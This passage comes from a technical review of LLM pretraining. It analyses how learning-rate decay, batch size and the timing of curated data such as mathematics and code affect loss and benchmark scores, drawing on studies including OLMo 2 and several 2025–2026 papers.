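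They also looked for the valley directly by training a 124-million-parameter model and measuring the loss at points on the straight line between its parameters at 20 and 25 billion tokens. When the learning rate had stayed constant, the loss dipped in the middle, as it would if the two models sat on opposite sides of the valley. When the rate had decayed over those 5 billion tokens, the loss fell all the way from the earlier parameters to the later ones. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025), Dremov, Hägele and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of the loss surface for a 210-million-parameter model. They found a visible valley at the start of the decay, a fainter one halfway through, and only a basin at the end. Both results are consistent with the valley account, though a one- or two-dimensional slice of a space with more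 than a hundred million dimensions can't prove much about its overall shape.

OLMo 2 reports that models trained with different peak learning rates ended at almost the same loss after decay. Similarly, in *Straight to Zero*, final losses across an eightfold range of peak rates spread over 0.31 when the rate stayed constant and over 0.03 when it fell to zero. These results fit the river-valley picture only partly. Decay removes most of the penalty for a high rate, as one would expect if that penalty is height above the river. But the model with the highest rate doesn't finish clearly ahead, which it should if distance downstream were simply proportional to the rate.

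Wen and colleagues also propose a reason why the valley exists, and it bears on what a model can learn late. Some tokens are nearly certain given what precedes them, such as the last word of a well-known fact, while others could reasonably be many things. They built a toy language in which each city has its own distribution of first names, and a model has to predict a resident's name from the city. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of people in city $i$ with name $j$, the sharpness of the loss for that city at the best parameters is

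$$U_i = 1 - \sum_j P_{ij}^2$$

In this toy model, the loss surface has a sharpness of 0.18 for a city where nine people in ten are called Ken and the tenth has one other name. For a city with ten equally common names, the sharpness is 0.9, five times as high. The predictable cities form the river and the unpredictable ones form the hillsides. The model mostly learns near-certain names while the learning rate is constant, and mostly improves its probabilities for uncertain names during the decay. If the same holds for real text, a model needs a fairly high learning rate to learn new facts, and a very low one is better for refining probabilities it already roughly has. Wen and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and it is a big step from a table of cities and names to real text.

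### Which decay works best

Dremov and colleagues studied the decay phase by itself. They trained their model at a constant rate for 2.7 billion tokens and then lowered the rate to zero over another 0.7 billion, using many different curves. For each curve they ran the decay nine times, with the same data in different orders. Let $m_i$ be the finished models, $\bar m$ the model made by averaging their parameters, and $m^*$ a better reference model from longer training on the same data. The gap between a typical run and the reference then splits in two:

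$$\mathbb{E}_i[L(m_i)] - L(m^*) = \underbrace{L(\bar m) - L(m^*)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i[L(m_i)] - L(\bar m)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Variance here is the part of the error that comes from the order of the data, and bias is the part that remains after averaging over orders. Curves that keep the rate high for longer have less bias and more variance, because the model travels further but ends up in a more random place. The lowest totals of bias and variance came from $1-\sqrt{r}$ and from a straight line that starts at 70% of the constant rate. The two curves are similar, averaging 33% and 35% of the constant rate. The line did slightly better, which suggests that the square root is not special.

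The best decay curve changes if developers average several finished models, as OLMo 2's developers did. Curves that keep the learning rate high then do best, because averaging removes much of the variance. Dremov and colleagues ran four decays on separate portions of data and averaged the resulting models, but a single longer run on the same total amount of data still beat every average. They also found that changing AdamW's settings during the decay could matter as much as changing the curve.

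These experiments used one kind of text throughout. The curve also matters when a developer saves the most valuable text for the decay. With $1-\sqrt{r}$, the learning rate has halved after the first quarter of the decay, so most of that text arrives when updates are already small.

### The learning rate as a weight on each sample

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, state this problem in one line. The gradient at update $t$ is an average direction plus noise, $g_t = \mathbb{E}[g_t] + \epsilon_t$, and the update is

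$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\left(\mathbb{E}[g_t] + \epsilon_t\right)$$

Developers lower the learning rate $\eta_t$ to reduce noise in the updates, but this also shrinks the contribution of the expected gradient $\mathbb{E}[g_t]$, which is the useful signal from the data. The learning rate therefore acts as an implicit importance weight on each sample. When Luo and colleagues sorted web text so that the best came last, the sorting helped much less with a decaying learning rate than with a constant one.

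The rate at the moment of an update is only half of the matter, because later updates can undo it. With AdamW, one can calculate how much of each update is left at the end. Besides following the gradient, AdamW shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step. This is called weight decay, and it is separate from learning-rate decay. Write $\lambda$ for its strength and $u_t$ for AdamW's rescaled gradient, a running average of recent gradients divided by their typical size. The update is

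$$\theta_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta_t u_t$$

If we define $x_t = -u_t/\lambda$, this becomes

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} + \eta_t\lambda\,x_t$$

This has the form of an exponential moving average (EMA). The new parameters are mostly the old ones, with a small share $\eta_t\lambda$ of something new mixed in. After two updates we have

$$\theta_2 = (1-\eta_2\lambda)(1-\eta_1\lambda)\,\theta_0 + (1-\eta_2\lambda)\,\eta_1\lambda\,x_1 + \eta_2\lambda\,x_2$$

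and carrying on to update $T$ gives the share of update $i$ in the final parameters, its EMA coefficient:

$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

The factor $\eta_i\lambda$ is the update's share when it was made, and the product is the fraction of that share remaining after all later steps. The coefficients and the share of the random starting parameters add up to 1.

How quickly old updates fade depends on the timescale

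$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda T}$$

where $\eta$ is the peak rate. It measures the model's memory as a fraction of the run. Take $\tau=0.2$ and a run of 50,000 updates, so that $\eta\lambda$ is 0.0001. At a constant rate, each update begins with one ten-thousandth of the total weight, and after another 10,000 updates, a fifth of the run, it has about 37% of that left.

To find the weight on a whole stretch at the end of training, we don't need to add up the coefficients one by one. Whatever the last updates don't hold must be what they left of the older parameters. The weight on all updates after update $m$ is therefore

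$$\sum_{i=m+1}^{T} c_i = 1-\prod_{j=m+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)\;\approx\;1-\exp\left(-\frac{a f}{\tau}\right)$$

where $f$ is the length of the stretch as a fraction of the run and $a$ is the average learning rate in it as a share of the peak. For the last tenth, with $\tau=0.2$ and a constant rate, this is $1-e^{-0.5}$, or 39%. If the rate falls linearly to zero over that tenth, $a$ is a half and the weight is 22%. If it falls linearly over the whole run, $a$ is only 0.05 and the weight is 2.5%. Here are the same calculations for more schedules, leaving out warmup:

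| Schedule | Average rate in the last tenth, as a share of the peak | Weight on the last tenth, $\tau=0.2$ | Weight with almost no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 39% | 10% |
| Constant, then linear to zero over the last tenth | 50% | 22% | 5% |
| Constant, then $1-\sqrt{r}$ over the last tenth | 33% | 15% | 4% |
| Cosine over the whole run, to a tenth of the peak | 11% | 5% | 2% |
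| Linear over the whole run, to zero | 5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Cosine over the whole run, to zero | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

In the last column, $\lambda$ is so small that old updates hardly fade, so the coefficients are proportional to the learning rate. This is the simple weighting that Luo and colleagues describe. With the usual weight decay, late updates also gain weight relative to early ones because they have less time to fade.

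In the earlier run of 4 trillion tokens followed by 50 billion curated ones, a third of the mathematics arrived in the last eightieth of the tokens. With $\tau=0.2$ and a learning rate that stays constant until the switch and then decays linearly to zero, the late phase has about 3% of the total weight and a little over half of the weight on mathematics. If the same tokens arrive in the same order but the rate falls linearly from the start of the run, the late phase has about 0.04% of the total weight and less than 2% of the weight on mathematics.

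These figures measure the weight on each update, not its influence on what the model does. Late updates depend on the parameters that earlier updates produced. At a constant rate with $\tau=0.2$, the first half of training keeps only about 8% of the weight, but a model that had skipped it would have learned quite different things in the second half. *Straight to Zero* acknowledges that the moving-average view ignores this dependence, and uses the view as a conceptual model. An update can also have a large weight but little effect if it moves the parameters in a direction that is no longer useful by the end of training.

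### Testing the finished model on its own training data

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured retention directly. They took a finished model, went back through its training batches $B_1,\dots,B_T$ in their original order, and computed the loss on each one with the final parameters $\theta_T$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{re}}(t) = \mathcal{L}(B_t;\theta_T),\qquad t = 1,\dots,T$$

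The training re-evaluation curve shows a trained model's loss on each training batch, plotted by when the model saw that batch. All the batches come from the same mixture, so after smoothing, any slope in the curve comes from that timing. The curve would be flat if the model retained everything equally. Instead, the loss on early batches is about the same as on text the model has never seen, and the curve dips later in training.

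Which training batches a model does best on depends on the learning-rate schedule. Dremov and colleagues found that before the decay, their model did best on the batches it had seen most recently. After the decay, the curve of loss against batch position was U-shaped, with its lowest point before the end, because the learning rate was close to zero for the final updates and they had little effect. The *Straight to Zero* runs that decayed the learning rate to zero showed the same pattern.

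To test whether the curve helps decide where to place data, Bergsma and colleagues trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens each, with 45 billion from a general mixture without GitHub code and 5 billion from a mixture that was 30% GitHub code. They divided the run into ten equal parts and trained ten models, each with the code mixture in a different part. They did this for three learning-rate schedules and compared the models' loss on held-out text from the code mixture.

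With every schedule, the best place for the code was the tenth of the run where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. One schedule kept the learning rate constant after warmup until 70% of the run, then cut it to a hundredth of that value. With that schedule, the best place was before the cut, even though the ordinary training loss fell fastest after it. With a linear decay to zero, the last tenth was best. But the curve rose just before the end, so a smaller amount of code would probably have done better slightly earlier in that tenth.

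All thirty models did better on code than a model that had seen only the general mixture. But for each schedule, only the best of the ten placements beat spreading the code evenly over the whole run. The position where code helped most was also where leaving out general text raised the loss on general text most. Any data counts for more in a good position, so developers who put one kind of data there lose more from leaving out the data it replaces.

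The published settings give a $\tau$ of about 0.10, so we can compare these results with the EMA coefficients. With the sudden cut, the tenth of the run just before the cut holds about 61% of the weight and everything after it only 3%, which agrees with the test. With the linear decay, the last tenth holds about 5%, while the seventh and eighth tenths hold about 19% each. Based on the coefficients alone, we would have put the code in the seventh and eighth tenths, but the last tenth was better. Late data thus counts for more than its share of the weight suggests.

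Bergsma and colleagues explain the difference by drift. Every batch has its own best parameters nearby, and as training moves the model along, that nearby best point moves too. An old update may still be present in the final parameters, yet point towards a place that no longer suits even its own batch. To allow for this, they predict the shape of the curve from the coefficients and the fraction of training completed, $s$:

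$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{re}}(s) = 1 - c(s)^{1/2}\,s^{m}$$

A larger exponent $m$ gives early data less weight. A rule for $m$ fitted on models of 111 million parameters predicted the curves of models up to 3.3 billion parameters with a correlation of about 98%. Developers can therefore estimate the curve before training starts.

The same approach worked in a test closer to actual practice. Bergsma and colleagues took a 3.9-billion-parameter model that had finished training on 900 billion tokens, raised its learning rate again, and trained it on 18 billion more while lowering the rate linearly to zero. They tried putting 1.3 billion tokens of math-heavy text halfway through this extra training and at the end. Putting it halfway through worked better at all three peak learning rates they tried, although the differences were small. At the highest peak rate, the model finished worse at math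 than it had started, even when the math-heavy text came halfway through.

That last result shows a limit of the method. The highest rate produced the deepest dip in the curve, so the model fitted the text it saw there very well, but this did not carry over to new text on the same subject. A low re-evaluation loss can mean that a model has learned something general or that it has memorised particular documents. Bergsma and colleagues found the curve reliable for choosing a position within one schedule, but not for choosing between schedules. They also note a conflict with earlier work on the Pythia models, in which the passages a model could reproduce word for word were spread almost evenly over training. They argue that exact reproduction is too coarse a measure to detect smaller differences in loss. This is plausible, but it means that "retention" depends on how it is measured.

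They use the same reasoning to explain why adding GSM8K training problems late in training helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 but not the 405-billion-parameter version. According to Meta's report, the larger model's learning rate fell from $8\times10^{-7}$ to zero over its last 40 million tokens, or about three updates. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, those updates would account for about a ten-millionth of the final model, so it could hardly have learned anything from them.

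The 40 million is probably a misprint for 40 billion, but the argument holds either way. About 2,500 updates at such low learning rates would still hold only 0.01% of the weight, although they contained 0.26% of the tokens. The argument assumes that Meta tested the GSM8K problems at these same rates. Meta's explanation was that the larger model already reasoned well enough not to need training on those problems. Both explanations may be true, and separating them would take another run of the large model with the same problems at a higher learning rate.

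## When should scarce high-quality data enter training?

Bergsma and colleagues fixed a learning-rate schedule and then looked for the best point in training to place a block of code data, but a developer can choose the schedule and the placement together. Suppose 21 billion tokens of training remain, of which 2.1 billion can be good mathematical text. The developer could save all the mathematics for the last tenth, spread it over the last half at 20% of each batch, or mix it in at 10% from now on. All three plans use the same text and the same compute.

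Let $\gamma(t)$ be the share of curated text in the batch at update $t$, $T$ the number of updates left, and $\alpha$ the curated share of all the remaining tokens. Every plan has to satisfy

$$\int_0^T \gamma(t)\,dt = \alpha T$$

and the problem is to find the $\gamma$ that gives the lowest loss on curated text at the end. Different experiments have given opposite answers, and most of the disagreement comes from the learning rate.

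### Saving the best for last

Luo and colleagues tested the simplest version of this idea, sorting documents by quality. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same 30 billion tokens of web text in random order, from worst to best, or from best to worst. A classifier scored each document by how closely it resembled instruction data and popular explanations on Reddit.

Going from worst to best lowered the validation loss most at a constant learning rate, and the advantage over random order shrank as the decay became longer or went lower. The validation set consisted of high-quality pages, so the sorted runs finished on the text most like the test. This makes the loss a rather generous measure of sorting, and the averages over eight benchmarks show smaller differences:

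| Learning rate | Random order | Worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, to near zero | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| WSD, to near zero | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with the last six checkpoints averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 |

As expected, sorting helped most when the learning rate stayed constant. It also helped a little with cosine decay but hurt a little with WSD, although cosine gives late data even less weight than WSD does. Differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be due to chance.

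Luo and colleagues also tried a compromise called folding, in which they split the data into three parts and sorted each part separately. Some of the best text arrives early, while the learning rate is still high. With cosine decay, folding gave a lower loss than sorting all the data together, but a higher loss than random order. With a constant learning rate, sorting all the data together worked best.

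They propose two remedies. One is a milder decay that ends at about a third of the peak learning rate instead of near zero. The other is to keep the rate constant and average the last few checkpoints, which removes much of the noise without making the updates smaller. Combining a milder decay with averaging and sorted data raised the benchmark average by 1.64 points over random order with standard decay. They chose the final rate by comparing several on the same benchmarks, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller.

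Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment in a setup closer to mid-training, with ordinary web text first and a smaller, better set second. Sorting within both phases and averaging checkpoints raised the average score from 47.49 to 48.69. Sorting only the second phase gave 47.45, which is no gain. They suggest that putting the worst web pages first gives the model time to forget them. If so, part of the benefit of sorting depends little on when the best data appear.

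### Mixing it in earlier

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, with only 4 million unique tokens from a target domain (mathematics, code or instruction following). Developers normally replay general text to prevent forgetting. In their experiments, replay also lowered the loss on new text from the target domain, even though it made the training data less like that domain.

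They expressed the improvement as data efficiency. They trained reference models on different amounts of target text and fitted a curve to the losses, which let them estimate how much target text the reference method would need to reach any given loss. If a new method is twice as data-efficient as an old one, the old one would need twice as much target text to match its loss.

In their mid-training experiments, the baseline put all the target text at the end with no replay. Replay alone raised data efficiency by a factor of 1.53 for code, 1.85 for mathematics and 2.06 for instructions. When they could also move some of the target text into the earlier phase, the best factor stayed at 1.53 for code but rose to 2.49 for mathematics and 4.80 for instructions. Replay stopped helping once three quarters of the target text came early. Liu and colleagues similarly found that a very high share of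 code helps when it starts early and hurts when it starts late.

The learning rate probably explains part of this result. The models trained for 1,024 updates, and one batch was about as large as the whole target collection, so repeating the collection 32 times took 32 updates. Kotha and Liang lowered the rate linearly to zero over the last tenth of training, about 102 updates. If the target text was saved for the last 32 updates, the rate had already fallen to 31% of its peak when that text first appeared, and it averaged about 16% of the peak from then on. If three quarters of the final stage is replay, the same target text is spread over 128 updates and the average rate is about 60% of the peak.

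Other results from the same experiments support this. When the target text came last, decaying the learning rate over the final tenth of the run was 28 times as data-efficient for mathematics as decaying it over the whole run. In some earlier runs with a cosine schedule, saving the target text for the end was worse than mixing it in evenly.

Kotha and Liang offer two other explanations. The first is that the loss jumps when the data suddenly change, and replay softens the jump or gives the model more time to recover. The second is that replay may prevent overfitting, where a model fits the peculiarities of a small sample. They show this in a toy regression with 400 dimensions, where fitting only a few target points gives a worse answer than ignoring them, and adding general points reduces the error.

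Their main results are losses measured on very small models, which scored no better than chance on benchmarks. They also tested replay when fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where it raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points on web navigation and up to 2 points on questions in Basque. In these tests, they added replay data without reducing the target data, so the models with replay also trained for longer.

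### Using the same text more than once

A developer can use scarce text both early and late in training by repeating it. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied repetition in more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. They found that models could make 15 to 20 passes over scarce text mixed with fresh general text before the loss on the scarce text's domain began to rise. Earlier research on repeating an entire dataset had led to a rule of thumb of about four passes. The general text keeps the model learning and makes it harder to overfit the repeated text.

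Developers can also loosen their quality filter instead of repeating the same data more. When Sedova and colleagues used only the top 1% of web pages as their scarce source, the loss after 30 billion tokens was 2.80. With a broader filter that kept roughly the top 10%, it was 2.33. The narrower filter did better at first, but the broader one overtook it after about 5 billion tokens, as repeating the smaller set became less useful.

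The safe number of passes is less certain than these results suggest. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that about five passes were best for mathematics and fewer for code, Wikipedia and medical text. Their unique target text made up 2.5% to 10% of the run, so five passes filled 12.5% to 50% of it. Larger models did best with slightly more repetition when training length grew with model size. When the length stayed fixed, larger models overfitted sooner, as Sedova and colleagues also found. Both groups judged the data by loss.

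### Choosing the data and learning rate together

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows how results favoring late and early use of high-quality data can both be right. The researchers pretrained a 630-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text at a constant learning rate, then continued for 21 billion tokens under many training plans. Mathematical text made up 10%, 25% or 47.75% of the continuation, and no run repeated any of it. In the main set of plans, the model saw only web text until a switch, then a fixed mixture of web and mathematical text until the end. For a given amount of mathematical text, a mixture richer in it meant a later switch.

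With 10% mathematics and a learning rate that fell throughout the continuation, saving all the mathematics for the end gave a loss of 1.679 on new mathematical text. A 20% mixture over the last half gave a lower loss, 1.611, which agrees with Kotha and Liang. With the same data plans and a constant learning rate, the ranking reversed, and saving all the mathematics for the end was best at 1.542, which agrees with Luo and colleagues.

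The researchers then varied when the decay began. These are the lowest losses they found on mathematical text for each amount of mathematics, with the share of mathematics after the switch in brackets:

| Learning rate during the continuation | 10% mathematics | 25% mathematics | 47.75% mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout | 1.611 (20%) | 1.502 (40%) | 1.419 (70%) |
| Constant | 1.542 (100%) | 1.472 (100%) | 1.422 (100%) |
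| Falls from the moment mathematics enters | 1.539 (100%) | 1.448 (100%) | 1.383 (100%) |
| Falls over the last 40% of the mathematics phase | 1.516 (100%) | 1.428 (100%) | 1.369 (100%) |

The best plan was to switch completely to mathematics, keep the learning rate high, and lower it only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the start of the decay, the best decay took up the last 10% to 40% of training after mathematics (or code, in two of the sets) was introduced. Most of the gain came from waiting until the new data arrived to lower the rate. With 10% mathematics, starting the decay at the switch instead of at the beginning of the continuation lowered the best loss by 0.071, and waiting longer lowered it by another 0.024.

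Delaying the learning-rate decay mattered more in a mixture-of-experts model with 2.99 billion parameters, only some of which are used for each token. In one comparison, starting the decay when mathematics entered gave a loss of 1.649, worse than the 1.618 from a constant rate. Decaying over the last fifth of the mathematics phase gave 1.608. Introducing mathematics suddenly also disrupted how the model assigned tokens to experts, a problem that introducing it gradually largely avoided.

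Kotha and Liang's tuning results don't fit the rule that learning-rate decay should start after the new data enter. Without replay, they got the best results by decaying over the last 5% to 10% of training, although the target text filled only the last 3%. Their target phase had 32 updates and repeated the same text in each, so it may have needed a lower learning rate to avoid overfitting. The rule is well supported for text that the model sees once, but it may not hold for a tiny collection repeated dozens of times.

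The joint-schedule experiments also measured only loss, mostly on the curated text. Plans that lowered the loss on mathematics usually raised it on web text when the learning rate was constant or began to decay as mathematics entered. A developer who cares about both may prefer a less extreme switch. The loss at the end of mid-training may not reflect the benefits of seeing the data earlier. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* cites research in which repeating domain data during pretraining helped models keep their general abilities through later fine-tuning.

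### Why the learning rate changes the answer

The researchers explain the reversal with a model simple enough to solve. Its loss is quadratic, and its parameters represent features that web text and mathematics share, features found only in mathematics, and features found only in web text. Both kinds of data train the shared features equally well, so the data schedule affects the final mathematics loss only through the mathematics-only features.

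Let $R(s)$ be the total learning rate applied to mathematical data after time $s$:

$$R(s) = \int_s^T \eta(t)\,\gamma(t)\,dt$$

The expected loss on mathematics at the end is then

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = A + \underbrace{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i(0)^2\,e^{-2\lambda_i R(0)}}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{h}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\,\nu_i\int_0^T \eta(s)^2\,e^{-2\lambda_i R(s)}\,ds}_{\text{variance}}$$

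$A$ is the loss from shared features. For each mathematics-only feature $i$, $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly it appears in mathematical text, $\theta_i(0)$ is the model's initial error on it, and $\nu_i$ is the amount of gradient noise. The constant $h$ is the time between updates.

The bias is the error that remains because the model hasn't trained on enough mathematics at a high enough rate. The variance is the remaining noise from all the updates. Noise that enters at time $s$ shrinks by a factor that depends on $R(s)$, because only later mathematical updates can correct it.

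If the learning rate is constant, $R(0)=\eta\alpha T$ for any order of the data, so every plan has the same bias. The variance is lowest when as much of the mathematics as possible remains unused at every step, which means putting all of it at the end. The best plan is therefore an abrupt switch from pure web text to pure mathematics.

If the learning rate falls, the order changes the bias as well. Suppose mathematics makes up 10% of the tokens and the rate falls linearly from $\eta_0$ to zero. Saving the mathematics for the last tenth of training gives $R(0)=0.005\,\eta_0T$, while spreading it evenly gives $0.05\,\eta_0T$, ten times as much. Moving some mathematics earlier lowers the bias but leaves less mathematics to correct the noise that enters afterwards. The researchers prove that the abrupt switch is no longer optimal if the rate falls by more than about 37% and mathematics is scarce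 enough. For the decay in their experiments, which ended at a fiftieth of the peak rate, mathematics must make up less than about 62% of the tokens.

With further assumptions about how the strengths of the features are distributed, and a long enough run, they find the best plan exactly. It has three stages, starting with pure web text and ending with pure mathematics. In the middle stage, the share of mathematics rises as the rate falls:

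$$\gamma^*(t) = C\,\eta(t)^{-2(b-1)/(b+1)}$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $b>1$ depends on the distribution of features. If $b=2$, the share of mathematics quadruples while the rate falls to an eighth.

The experiments only partly support this shape. With 10% mathematics and a learning rate that fell throughout, a gradual rise to pure mathematics gave a loss of about 1.66, lower than the abrupt switch (1.679) but higher than the steady 20% mixture (1.611). None of the tested plans exactly matched the theory's three stages, so a better-chosen rise might still beat the steady mixture.

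The same model also supports delaying the decay when a long run switches completely to a small amount of mathematics late in training. Under similar assumptions, the best decay provably begins strictly after the switch. Noise in the mathematics-only features builds up during the long web phase, and removing it takes strong updates on the mathematics data. A short decay then removes the noise that those updates add.

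This argument depends heavily on the assumption that web batches add noise to mathematics-only features even though they provide no information about them. If each batch disturbed only the features that appear in it, the formula would give the same loss for every data order at a constant learning rate, and late data would have no advantage. The assumption is plausible for a real network, where the same parameters serve many purposes, so training on web text can disturb what the network has learned about mathematics.

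### Quality as less noise

In *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead assume that good and bad data teach the same thing, but that bad data are noisier. The model has to learn a function $f^*$ from examples $y=f^*(x)+\epsilon$, where the random error $\epsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2_{\text{good}}$ in good data and a larger $\sigma^2_{\text{bad}}$ in the rest. This assumption describes filtering out garbled pages better than it describes switching from web text to mathematics.

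They also keep the learning rate constant and vary the batch size instead. A larger batch averages out more noise, much as a lower rate does, but it uses up more data per update. If $b(t)$ is the batch size and $\sigma^2_{\text{eff}}(t)$ the average error variance of the mixture at time $t$, the excess loss after training for time $t$ is, up to constant factors,

$$E(t) \approx t^{-s} + \eta\int_0^t K(t-\tau)\,\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{eff}}(\tau)}{b(\tau)}\,d\tau,\qquad K(u)=(u+1)^{-(2-1/\beta)}$$

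The first term represents what the model has yet to learn and shrinks with more updates. The integral represents the remaining noise, and $K$ gives older noise less weight. The exponent $s$ is small for hard problems, and $\beta$ describes how quickly successive features become less important.

Zhu and colleagues find two regimes. If $s>1-1/\beta$, noise is the main obstacle, and the best use of good data is to reduce the batch size when they arrive. If good data have a quarter of the error variance, the batch can shrink to a quarter of its size without making updates noisier, so the same number of tokens allows four times as many updates. In this regime it doesn't matter when the good data arrive, as long as the batch size changes with them.

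If $s<1-1/\beta$, the problem is hard enough that the number of updates is the main limit. The batch should then stay as small as the hardware allows for most of training and grow only in a final stretch to remove noise. The good data should come at the end.

A language model has to learn easy and hard things at once, so Zhu and colleagues combined the two answers into a schedule they call drop-stable-rampup. It cuts the batch size when curated data arrive, keeps it small for a while, then increases it and finally lowers the learning rate. Like the late decay in the joint-schedule experiments, this schedule makes strong use of the first curated text and removes noise later.

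The drop-stable-rampup learning-rate schedule was tested on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for each token. The model had already trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and continued for 108 billion more. Drop-stable-rampup averaged 51.46 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 49.76 for WSD and 48.48 for cosine decay. Its gains over WSD were largest in mathematics and code, including 4.2 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on MATH.

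According to the theory, dropping the batch size should help only when the data improve, and a separate test supports this. On curated data, cutting the batch size from 4,000 to 1,000 and then raising it to 8,000 scored 49.07, while raising it directly from 4,000 to 8,000 scored 47.71. On ordinary pretraining data, the schedule with the drop scored lower, at 33.24 compared with 33.79. A constant batch size of 2,000 made more updates than either schedule but scored only 46.94 on the curated data, so extra updates alone don't explain the gain.

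Zhu and colleagues also compared schedules on public data, using 300 billion tokens of educational web text followed by 30 billion of mathematics and code. Drop-stable-rampup beat the best alternative by 3.27 points on a 600-million-parameter model and by 5.25 on the 15-billion-parameter architecture. Apart from those in Kotha and Liang's fine-tuning tests, these are the largest models in the debate about when and how to use curated data, and they were judged on benchmarks, not just loss. However, every language-model run compared on curated data switched to it at the same point, so the experiments support the batch schedule but do not test the claim that timing stops mattering when noise is the obstacle.

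In the main comparison, WSD and cosine also kept a batch size of 4,096 throughout, while drop-stable-rampup started at 512. A WSD run with a small batch and an ordinary final decay would be a stronger baseline and might close some of the gap. Small batches also use hardware less efficiently, so drop-stable-rampup took 1.1 to 1.2 times as long as the alternatives to train on the same number of tokens. Zhu and colleagues do not claim that it would perform best with equal training time.

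## How much of the gain comes from the data, and how much from the learning-rate decay?

Models usually score much better after a late phase than before it, but curated data may not account for the whole gain. In a warmup-stable-decay run, the loss falls sharply during the decay even when the data stay the same, because the lower learning rate removes noise from the parameters. Developers still tend to credit the data. *MiniLingua* (2025), a report on a small model for European languages, is a typical example. Its developers switched to a mixture with 30% high-quality text for the last 10% of pretraining while lowering the learning rate linearly to zero, and they attribute the sharp fall in loss to the new data. As with microanneals, separating the two causes requires a control run without the new data. Liu and colleagues ran such a control by continuing on ordinary web text for the same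 number of tokens.

### Before and after in OLMo 2

Walsh and colleagues give scores for OLMo 2 at the end of general pretraining and again after the late phase:

| Model | Average of ten benchmarks | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 31.9 → 43.7 | 26.9 → 44.3 | 3.3 → 43.8 |
| 7B | 53.0 → 62.9 | 59.8 → 63.7 | 24.1 → 67.5 |
| 13B | 58.9 → 68.3 | 63.4 → 67.5 | 37.3 → 75.1 |
| 32B | 66.3 → 73.3 | 72.9 → 74.9 | 56.2 → 78.8 |

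The 7B model gained 9.9 points on average. The accompanying text gives 10.6, which doesn't match the scores. Two benchmarks account for almost two thirds of the total gain: GSM8K, which rose 43.4 points, and the reading test DROP, which rose 20.1. The median gain was about 5 points. Much of the improvement on GSM8K and DROP probably came from the benchmark-derived text in the late mixture.

### Subtracting the decay

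Walsh and colleagues also ran a control to separate the effects of the data and the learning-rate decay on these scores. They trained the 7B model from its 4-trillion-token checkpoint on several mixtures, including the old pretraining mixture, for 50 billion tokens each, and lowered the learning rate to zero in the same way each time.

| Late phase | Multiple-choice average | Written-answer average | MMLU | GSM8K sample |
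|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Old mixture | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Filtered web, code and reference text | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Filtered web and instructions | 74.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Filtered web and mathematics | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
| Filtered web, mathematics and instructions | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

Let $S_{\text{start}}$ be the score before the late phase, $S_{\text{old}}$ the score after a decay on the old mixture, and $S_{\text{new}}$ the score after the same decay on a new one. The total gain then splits into two parts:

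$$S_{\text{new}}-S_{\text{start}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{old}}-S_{\text{start}})}_{\text{decay}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{new}}-S_{\text{old}})}_{\text{data}}$$

For the mixture of filtered web text and mathematics, this gives:

| Benchmark | Total gain | From the decay | From the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice average | 6.1 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Written-answer average | 6.5 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| MMLU | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
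| GSM8K sample | 23.5 | −1.5 | 25.0 |

Lowering the learning rate without changing the data would have produced 70 to 80% of the gain on multiple-choice questions such as MMLU, but none of the gain in mathematics.

The written-answer tasks don't fit a simple division into general ability and mathematics, because the data account for 80% of the gain even though the tasks are not mainly about mathematics. The mathematical text seems to have been responsible, since adding it raised the average on these tasks by about 6 points both with and without instruction data. It is not obvious why it helped. Removing nearly all the code, which the developers did when they added mathematics, is probably not the reason, because they did the same in the instruction mixture and the average barely changed.

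Each row is a single run, so small differences mean little. Two other mixtures of filtered web text scored 73.5 on the multiple-choice average, slightly below the old mixture, so a data effect of 1.7 points is about as large as the differences between similar mixtures. On the 200-question GSM8K sample, the fall of 1.5 points is three questions, and the gap between 52.0 and 46.5 is eleven. Both could be chance, but the 25 points from the data are fifty questions, which is too many for chance to explain.

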